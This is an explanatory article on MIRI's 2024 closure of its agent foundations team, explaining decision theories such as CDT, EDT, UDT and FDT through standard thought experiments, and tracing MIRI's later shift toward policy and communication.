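# MIRI's 2024 closure of its agent foundations team and what became of its decision-theory and bargaining research

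## What was agent foundations research, and why did MIRI do it?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. Its researchers hope to use the results to align advanced AI, which means making very capable systems act as people would want them to. For about a decade, the main centre for this research was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, which closed its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. Much of the team's work was in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between acts, and most of its unfinished work in that field stems from a few thought experiments.

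### MIRI's priorities up to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders initially wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was plainly false, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem, now usually called alignment.

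From roughly 2006 to 2012, the institute mostly built two communities, one of people who cared about risks to human survival and one of people who wanted to reason better in general. The second group gathered on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, LessWrong became the main place for discussing the new decision theories.

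In 2013 MIRI made agent foundations its chief research programme. In 2017 its leaders moved their main effort to new research directions that needed many more engineers, and they kept much of that work private. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris called his technical work "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the new research had "largely failed". Agent foundations had continued alongside it on a smaller scale, and by 2024 it had not been MIRI's first priority for about seven years.

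### Why study decision theory for the sake of AI?

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), contains MIRI's fullest case for its agent foundations research. They argued that testing a system cannot show that it will decide well in situations its programmers never imagined. That requires knowing why its way of deciding is a good one, which in turn requires an exact account of what a good decision is. Someone who cannot state what the best decision would be even in theory, with unlimited computing power, is probably not ready to build a system that approximates it.

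The exact account is harder to give than it first appears. The agent has to work out how much utility (a number for how good an outcome is) each available act would bring on average, then take the act with the highest average. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world will output only one particular act. To score the others, it has to model a world in which the same fixed program outputs a different act, and there is more than one way to model that.

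Philosophers have two standard theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. In everyday life the two theories nearly always agree. They can recommend different acts when something is correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it, such as an earlier prediction of that choice.

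People rarely encounter exact copies of themselves or anyone who can predict their choices by reading their brains, but a computer program may encounter the equivalent of both. Its owner can run it on many machines, its programmers can simulate it before they release it, and a rival who steals the source code can work out how it will respond to a threat. Even imperfect prediction can make CDT and EDT recommend different actions, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an AI whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

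### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. Before leaving, she put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

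An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what is in box B. If it takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, and the expected sum is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, box B is 99% likely to be empty, and the expected sum is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes only box B. With these payoffs, it would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

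A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in box B or already absent, so nothing it does now can change the probability *p* that the box is full. Taking only box B has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The agent therefore takes both. The predictor has usually predicted this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

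Many philosophers accept this result and still defend taking both boxes. They argue that the problem simply rewards irrational people, which is no criticism of rational ones. A predictor could also enrich only those who pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and that would be no reason to choose acts alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet predictor rewards a method of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor rewards agents only for which boxes they will take, however they decide, and any agent is free to take one. That seems a fair reply to the charge that the problem is rigged. It does not settle the main disagreement between the two camps, which is whether to judge a choice by how well agents who make it tend to do or by what it brings about once the boxes are full.

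EDT has problems too. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that trades on the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code and knows whether there is a scandal decides to send it a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal (a loss of $100 million) and refusing would mean there is one (a loss of $150 million), so it pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average, from the 0.4% chance of a scandal. An agent that would pay faces the same risk and also pays $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases, for an average loss of $100.2 million.

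### Could an AI repair its own decision theory?

One objection is that a clever AI would notice such weaknesses and rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that it would want to, and asked what a CDT agent would turn itself into.

Suppose someone is about to copy the agent and have it play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent sees that its code will cause both players' behaviour, so it rewrites itself to cooperate and gets 2 instead of 1. If its chance to rewrite itself comes just after the copying instead, each player reasons that changing its own code won't affect the other, so neither rewrites itself and both defect. The agent's preferences and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the timing of the choice differs.

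A CDT agent that rewrites itself will generally prepare for any prediction based on examining it after the rewrite, but ignore predictions based on how it was before. People at MIRI nicknamed the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT". Soares and Fallenstein showed how to exploit it in a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of the AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The AI would do best to become a system that never pays, because he would foresee this from the old code and leave the AI alone. But a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change the old code or a prediction based on it, so it sees becoming such a system as a pure loss. In some versions, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the change.

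So an AI that starts with the wrong theory may switch to a different wrong theory and have no incentive to change it again. It is less clear how much this matters for safety, because the argument applies only if an adversary can read or reconstruct the AI's early code. A system far enough ahead of all its rivals might never face such an adversary.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

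EDT gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but both standard theories fail on a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted to LessWrong in March 2009. The puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*, is also the quickest way to see what "updateless" means. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what anyone would do, says that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it would like $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The game will not be repeated.

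With the coin already on the table, paying is a loss of $100 and nothing else. CDT and EDT agents both refuse. Before the toss the sum looks different:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that refuses to pay can expect $0. Both kinds of agent would therefore promise to pay if asked beforehand, but would refuse once they saw tails. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an AI with this kind of inconsistency has a reason to modify itself, which is risky.

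Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the inconsistency by changing what the agent chooses. An ordinary agent observes something, updates its probabilities and picks the best act. A UDT agent picks a policy, a complete list of which act to perform after each possible observation, and scores it using its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. It then performs the act listed for what it actually observes. In the mugging, the two policies worth comparing are "pay on tails", with an expected value of $4,950, and "refuse on tails", with an expected value of $0, so the agent pays. It knows the coin landed tails but doesn't use that knowledge to reconsider its policy. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, presents the same advice as cooperating with one's past self, which some readers may find easier to accept.

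*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the puzzle as equivalent to a small card game that needs no supernatural being. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best option, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will take an unshown card to be high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. Never showing is the better policy, but it requires her to hide even a low card, when showing it would save her money in that game.

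A commenter under Nesov's post objected that there could also be a "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Whether it is wise to be someone who pays Omega then depends on how likely one is to meet each of them. With the amounts in Nesov's post, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about one third. Defenders of UDT can accept this, because the theory was always relative to a prior. Its recommendations therefore depend heavily on which prior the agent has.

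### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky had by then been working for some time on timeless decision theory (TDT), whose main idea is that an agent should choose as though it controlled every instance of its own decision process, including the one in a predictor's head. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, doubted that Yudkowsky would publish soon, and in August 2009 he combined ideas from LessWrong discussions with some of his own to form an alternative. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI that has its own source code and a string of data holding all its memories and sensations, and must choose a string to output. The post set out what soon became known as UDT. Yudkowsky published his own account of TDT in 2010. TDT gave what MIRI considered the right answer in Newcomb's problem, but UDT displaced it because a TDT agent still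 updates on what it sees and so refuses to pay Omega.

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote up the approach for academic philosophers as functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision procedure computes, wherever that function is computed. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Rob Bensinger explains that MIRI meant the name to cover a family of theories close to UDT. In the same conversation, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI classified the options by whether one identifies with one's algorithm or one's body, whether one evaluates choices causally or evidentially, and whether one updates. His colleague Abram Demski said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about these questions agreed on identifying with the algorithm,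 but that the other two questions were still open. He thought it reasonable to hold that updatelessness was doomed.

Dai raised a different doubt in *On the purposes of decision theory research*, where he wrote that he did not expect human researchers to solve decision theory definitively. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, so nobody can prove that a theory has none. He thought it more promising to work out how an AI could do philosophy well enough to find the flaws itself.

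### The team and *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant were the best-known members of the agent foundations team that left MIRI in 2024, and *Embedded Agency* is their best-known joint work. It came out as an illustrated sequence of posts in 2018 and as a paper the following year. *Embedded Agency* begins with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game from the outside, pressing buttons and watching the screen, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she cannot hold an exact model of it because she is smaller than it is. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, can alter herself, and may have copies. Demski and Garrabrant say that nearly all existing theory describes Alexei, while any real AI will be in Emmy's position.

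"Embedded Agency" divides the difficulties of an embedded agent like Emmy into four overlapping problems. The first is decision theory. The second, embedded world-models, is how to reason about a world too big to fit in the agent's head. The third, robust delegation, is how the agent can build a successor more intelligent than itself that it can trust. The fourth, subsystem alignment, concerns parts of an agent that start to pursue their own aims.

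One of their examples shows that the trouble arises even in a simple choice. A program with access to its own source code has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the program proved "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", it would take the 5. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and a program that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

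The banknote example mattered to Demski and Garrabrant because it exposes a confusion about what it means to consider an action one will not take, in a case where everything else about the world is known. They did not expect future machines to mishandle banknotes in this way.

"Embedded Agency" calls updateless decision theory (UDT) an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems. But UDT has an agent do what its earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Emmy, the paper's example of an agent that is part of its environment, is too small to do that. She will keep thinking of possibilities that were not in her prior, and her earlier self cannot have chosen a policy for them.

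## What did MIRI decide in 2024, and why?

MIRI made two separate decisions that people often conflate. In 2023 it put public communication and policy ahead of research, a change it explained at length in January 2024. In June 2024 it announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. The new priorities did not settle whether the team would stay. In the eight months between first making them public and announcing the team's departure, MIRI told its readers three times that it would continue to support technical research.

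### The programme that failed first

MIRI began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 because it was disappointed with its 2017 research directions, which aimed at a new way to build AI. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network bit by bit until the network performs well. Because nobody designs the resulting network, it is hard to know what goals it has. Soares hoped to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent and would be easier to align.

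In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, quoted Soares on why the project had failed. Soares was unsure whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. He had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly. He thought alignment researchers had to succeed before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) arrived, and that they should drop any project too slow to meet that deadline. Three and a half years later, MIRI gave much the same reason for parting with the agent foundations team.

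Agent foundations itself fared rather well in the 2020 review. Bourgon picked two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical account of agency that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses considered, as it may for Emmy. Demski chose a revised argument against causal decision theory as one of his highlights, calling it a "large-ish decision theory result".

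Over the next two years MIRI supported both agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, while its leaders looked for a better plan and did not find one. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its staff was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022, according to figures it published with a later fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025).

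### Communication becomes the first priority

MIRI first gave public notice of a new direction in October 2023, when Gretta Duleba, its new communications manager, wrote in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that MIRI was continuing to support technical research but that this was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Bourgon had taken over as chief executive, on trial from February and officially from June. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Soares explained that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Growing public awareness of AI had opened some political ones, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to pursue them.

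Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was promising, so under the new arrangement the board gave each of them a separate budget for it, in addition to the research that MIRI funded as a whole. This is relevant to what happened to the agent foundations team because a line of research could depend heavily on the confidence of one or two people.

Bourgon gave the full reasoning in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, writing that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about this for years, but their view of the alternative had changed.

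They had expected governments to ignore the problem, but the response in 2023 surprised them. Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended in December, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

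Meanwhile, the time left for research seemed to be shrinking. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, largely because one person answered 52.

MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

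This is an argument for putting the next dollar or hour into policy. It doesn't show that existing research is worthless, and Bourgon didn't treat it as if it did. Research remained one of MIRI's three objectives, along with policy and communications, and he said that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding its research team.

At least one colleague thought that even this gave research too small a role. In a dissenting footnote to Bourgon's post, they supported a push for regulation in the short term but argued that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run. They wanted MIRI to do more technical work that regulators could use, such as developing safety standards, and to draw on its experience in agent foundations for the underlying theory.

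In April 2024 Harlan Stewart revived MIRI's newsletter after a gap of almost two years, and repeated that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. He also announced a new research team for technical AI governance, the technical side of regulating AI. The team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies, answer government consultations and advise policymakers. Its two members were Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to between five and eight people by the end of the year. Two months later, MIRI announced that it was parting with other researchers.

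### The team leaves

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that "Scott Garrabrant and others" from its agent foundations team would part ways with MIRI at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available, and they had turned to other things.

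The stated reason was therefore about time. Someone who believed that all the team's results were correct and important could still agree with it if they thought the theory needed thirty more years and AGI was nine years away. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of the most crucial challenges facing humanity. But it did not estimate how long the remaining problems would take, so outsiders cannot check the judgement. By MIRI's own account, that judgement was mainly Soares's and Yudkowsky's. The team had started under their sponsorship, so it was very vulnerable once both of them lost hope in it.

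According to Bourgon's January post, the two men also believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to make themselves more intelligent first, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to these smarter successors. Anyone who thinks this will doubt that today's researchers would solve the problem even with more time, so the view may have influenced MIRI's decision, although MIRI did not mention it in June.

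MIRI named two alternatives that it said its senior leaders had explored. The first was to redirect the team to different work, which MIRI did not specify. One possibility would have been theory to support safety standards, which the dissenter had proposed in January. That would have meant giving up much of what made the team distinctive, since regulators have little immediate use for a better theory of counterfactuals.

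The second option was to make the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations for a project and handles its accounts and legal obligations, so the project doesn't have to set up its own charity. Restricted funding is money that the charity may spend only on that project. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The agent foundations team would have had to find its own donors, but MIRI could have continued to handle its administration. MIRI's only explanation for rejecting both options was that parting ways "made the most sense".

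MIRI does not seem to have closed the team for lack of money. In a December update, MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and to finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Its finances looked somewhat tighter in the first half of the year, when it was planning to hire and expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending by December. But it never gave cost as a reason, and a team funded by restricted donations would have drawn little from MIRI's own funds.

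By December MIRI had written that alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. It was still supporting "some" alignment research.

### If the aim is a pause, why not fund the research?

Readers on LessWrong quickly pointed out an apparent contradiction. One accepted that abstract theory no longer suited an organisation that was mostly campaigning for a pause in AI development, but argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something. If MIRI thought somebody had to solve the theoretical problems before anyone could safely build superintelligence, the reader asked, why would it not at least host the people working on them? The reader added that even if the plan was to wait for human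 enhancement to produce more intelligent people, those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from.

Another reader made the point with arithmetic. If a pause lasts *T* years and researchers gain *r* useful insights per year, the pause yields *T* × *r* insights. Doubling its length adds nothing if the rate of progress halves, and a pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the danger. On this view, MIRI should have tried to raise *T* × *r* and was wrong to concentrate on *T* alone.

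A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more kinds of it in future. Its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves, though the employee considered the programme's existence net-positive. MIRI was open to projects that would pay off with a pause and to projects that would pay off without one, in alignment or outside it. It looked for promising projects that either fitted well at MIRI or were unlikely to happen anywhere else.

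That reply answers the charge of inconsistency, because a person can want a pause for the sake of alignment research and still doubt that one kind of it is a good use of the pause. It is less convincing as a reason not to host the team with other people's money. If the work does more good than harm and other donors will pay for it, low hopes are a weak reason to turn it away. MIRI would need some other reason, such as the demands on its managers' attention or the awkwardness of hosting a group its leaders did not believe in.

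How much the closure matters also depends on what sort of pause one expects. MIRI wants an open-ended halt that lasts until human understanding has changed drastically. That would leave time to recruit and train a new team from scratch, so there would be little benefit in keeping the old one together. If there is no halt and AGI comes within a decade, then on Soares and Yudkowsky's view the research will not produce useful results in time. The case for keeping the team is strongest if a halt happens but is short or fragile, because it then matters a great deal whether researchers are ready to use it from the first day. MIRI does not discuss that possibility in its public statements about the team, though it seems at least as likely as a halt that lasts for generations.

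Some of the team's supporters came to favour the split for a different reason. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might prove critical and should be ready for when AI systems could help advance it. After talking to the team, this person decided not to publish the letter, reasoning that in their own institution the researchers could raise money, set their agenda and control their budget, and would no longer work for an organisation that had little hope for their research. Another reader thought the split would let MIRI campaign more boldly without tying the researchers to its politics, and let the researchers approach funders who disliked those politics.

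The best reason for rejecting fiscal sponsorship is probably that a donor who opposed MIRI's political campaign would still have had to send the money through MIRI, although MIRI did not give this reason. But an independent institution could offer benefits only if someone set one up. When the newsletter came out, the team had not settled on a leadership or a common agenda, and an early attempt to set up a new home for former staff attracted little money.

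MIRI staff do not seem to have turned against the work afterwards. During the fundraiser at the end of 2025, one employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a clear success and said its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The same employee thought MIRI's large research push around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

### What MIRI has done since

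MIRI has since put most of its effort into its communications and governance teams. The governance researchers began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that companies use to train frontier AI, and what an international halt would look like. With Soares, Yudkowsky and others, they drafted a treaty, which they later developed into a fuller international agreement. They have also responded to government consultations and taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI.

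The communications team spent much of 2025 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had found it valuable, but that it was too early to assess the book's effect with any confidence. That caution seems right, since the evidence comes from MIRI's own conversations and no government has agreed to a halt.

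In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, partly to find out whether donors would pay for the new strategy. It aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two more gifts early in the new year: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The total of $16.3 million is about twice MIRI's median budget projection for 2026 and roughly tripled its reserves, so a lack of funds is unlikely to be what limits the amount of alignment research at MIRI now.

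MIRI's public programme has continued in the same direction in 2026. Its June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), introduced a daily AI news and commentary service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope of attracting readers who don't yet worry about extinction. The newsletter also listed six new papers by the governance team, an opinion article calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and many interviews and debates, but it reported no new alignment research. Later in the year Aaron Scher, one of the governance researchers, wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

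MIRI still does some alignment research. When Roko (2024), a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team listed "some alignment research (though much less than before)" among its activities. A year later, MIRI described the remaining alignment research as a small amount of in-house work. Its projected budget for 2026 allocated $2.3 million to research, out of a total of about $8 million. That $2.3 million also covers most of its governance work, and MIRI gave no separate figure for alignment.

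The newest statement comes from Duleba, who left MIRI on good terms near the beginning of 2026 and took up alignment research. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, a reader was surprised that MIRI was investing in alignment research at all. Duleba answered that MIRI had never stopped, although the work was now a much smaller part of what it did. She explained that MIRI did not want to halt AI forever, so somebody would eventually have to solve alignment. Another reader asked how many full-time researchers were working on it when she left, and she declined to say. Neither she nor MIRI mentioned a project on decision theory or bargaining in any of these descriptions of the remaining research.

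## What became of functional decision theory?

Functional decision theory (FDT) had changed little since Yudkowsky and Soares described it in 2017 when the team left in 2024. Their formula for choosing an act is exact, but it requires a map of which facts depend on which mathematical results, and nobody has found a general way to draw that map. People were still debating FDT energetically in 2026, but mostly over whether its advice is sensible.

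### The formula

An FDT agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. In slightly shortened notation, the formula is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* in *A* that maximises E[*V* | do(*F* = *a*)]

- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- *P* is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary facts and also the results of calculations, such as the value of 6,288 + 1,048.
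- *G* is a graph in which arrows run from each fact to the facts that depend on it.
- *A* is the set of available acts, and *a* is any one of them.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E[*V*] is its probability-weighted average.
- *F* is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for whatever the agent's own decision procedure outputs when it runs on *P*, *G* and *x*.
- do(*F* = *a*) is an operation borrowed from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed the mathematics of causal graphs. The agent sets *F* to *a*, follows the arrows out of *F*, recalculates everything they reach and leaves the rest alone.

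The formula refers to itself, since *F* stands for the result of the calculation the agent is doing. This isn't a problem, because the agent only needs a label for the result, and programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, an agent and its twin sit in separate rooms. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both players run the same procedure on the same inputs, so the graph has arrows from *F* to both the agent's act and the twin's act. Setting *F* to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, so *V* is $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, so *V* is $1,000. The agent cooperates because that gives the higher *V*.

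An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on its own physical act instead of on *F*, and no arrow runs from that act to the twin's. Defecting therefore looks $1,000 better whatever the twin does, as taking both boxes did in Newcomb's problem. Both players defect, and each gets $1,000.

The two theories also treat observations differently. A CDT agent updates its beliefs on what it sees and then compares acts. An FDT agent intervenes on the output that its procedure gives *for that observation*, and leaves open whether it would have made the observation. Suppose an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce payment, but his predictions are 99% accurate. A CDT agent would see no reason to pay once in the city, so the driver usually leaves it behind. An FDT agent would pay,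 because it reasons that its output for "I am in the city" also determined the driver's prediction. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, those who would pay lose about $11,000 on average, while those who would refuse lose $990,000.

### The missing graph

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would also cooperate with its twin, since its own cooperation would be evidence that the twin will cooperate. EDT and FDT give different answers in the smoking lesion problem, which also shows how much depends on the graph. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking does not cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

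The statistics are those of Newcomb's problem under other names, with smoking in place of the extra $1,000 and cancer in place of the empty box. A CDT agent takes the sure $1,000 in both problems. An EDT agent, on the standard account, gives it up in both. An FDT agent gives it up in Newcomb's problem but smokes, and the difference comes from the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from *F* to the predictor's forecast, because she worked out what the agent's procedure would output. They draw none from *F* to the cancer, because a lesion doesn't work anything out. (They think the lesion problem is badly confused, since the agent has to be ignorant of its own desires, and they discuss it only for its place in the literature.)

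Those seem the right graphs, but Yudkowsky and Soares could draw them because they already knew the stories. An agent in the world would need a rule for drawing such graphs. Pearl explained how to infer the arrows in causal graphs from observation and experiment. No one has done the same for arrows that start at a mathematical result, and the 2017 paper describes this as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

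It is hard because, if the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate", asking what would happen if it output "defect" is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were 3,159. MIRI's researchers call this the problem of logical counterfactuals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, pointed out that mathematicians do suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime number, to begin a proof. But they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent did the same, it would conclude both that two-boxing would leave the second box empty and that it would leave a million dollars in it.

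Schwarz raised a less obvious difficulty: when an agent imagines its procedure giving a different answer to one problem, should it still assume that the procedure gives its usual answers to all others? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People also have a fair sense of how others' predictions of them would change if they were disposed to act differently. But the comparison with mathematicians is limited, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. An agent that can prove what it will do no longer has that uncertainty, which is how the program with the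 two banknotes went wrong.

Demski has argued that other theories have the same problem, because in a fully deterministic world, a CDT agent that asks what would happen if it acted otherwise is also imagining something impossible. Schwarz disagreed, arguing that someone who considers taking one box can imagine a world in which their decision procedure outputs "one box". He wondered why an FDT agent couldn't similarly suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible.

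Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines having a different decision procedure. They rejected it because the predictor has studied the agent's actual procedure. To get the right answer, the agent would also have to imagine a change in her forecasts of that procedure, which raises the original question again.

### Bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill made the best-known objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The objection is that FDT gives bad advice even if its graph is granted. In his example, someone must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated this person and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that they would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion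 trillion cases. The person is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

An FDT agent compares two policies for what to do if it sees the bomb. If its policy is to take Right, the predictor almost certainly foresees this, and the agent pays $100. If its policy is to take Left, the predictor almost certainly leaves the box empty and the agent pays nothing, but once in 10²⁴ cases the predictor errs and the agent burns to death. If burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, the second policy costs *D* ÷ 10²⁴ dollars on average, which is less than $100 unless *D* is greater than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion). People accept much larger risks of death for much smaller savings when they cross a road to a cheaper shop, so on any ordinary valuation, an FDT agent that sees the bomb still takes Left and burns to death.

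MacAskill thought this broke one of the most basic rules a decision theory should obey, which is that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

Demski answered that the error rate is part of the problem. An agent who would take Left has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of seeing the bomb, and he compared its complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls the bet irrational. He also held that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, because that determines the probabilities needed to judge a policy. But the gambling comparison leaves out an important difference, since a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live.

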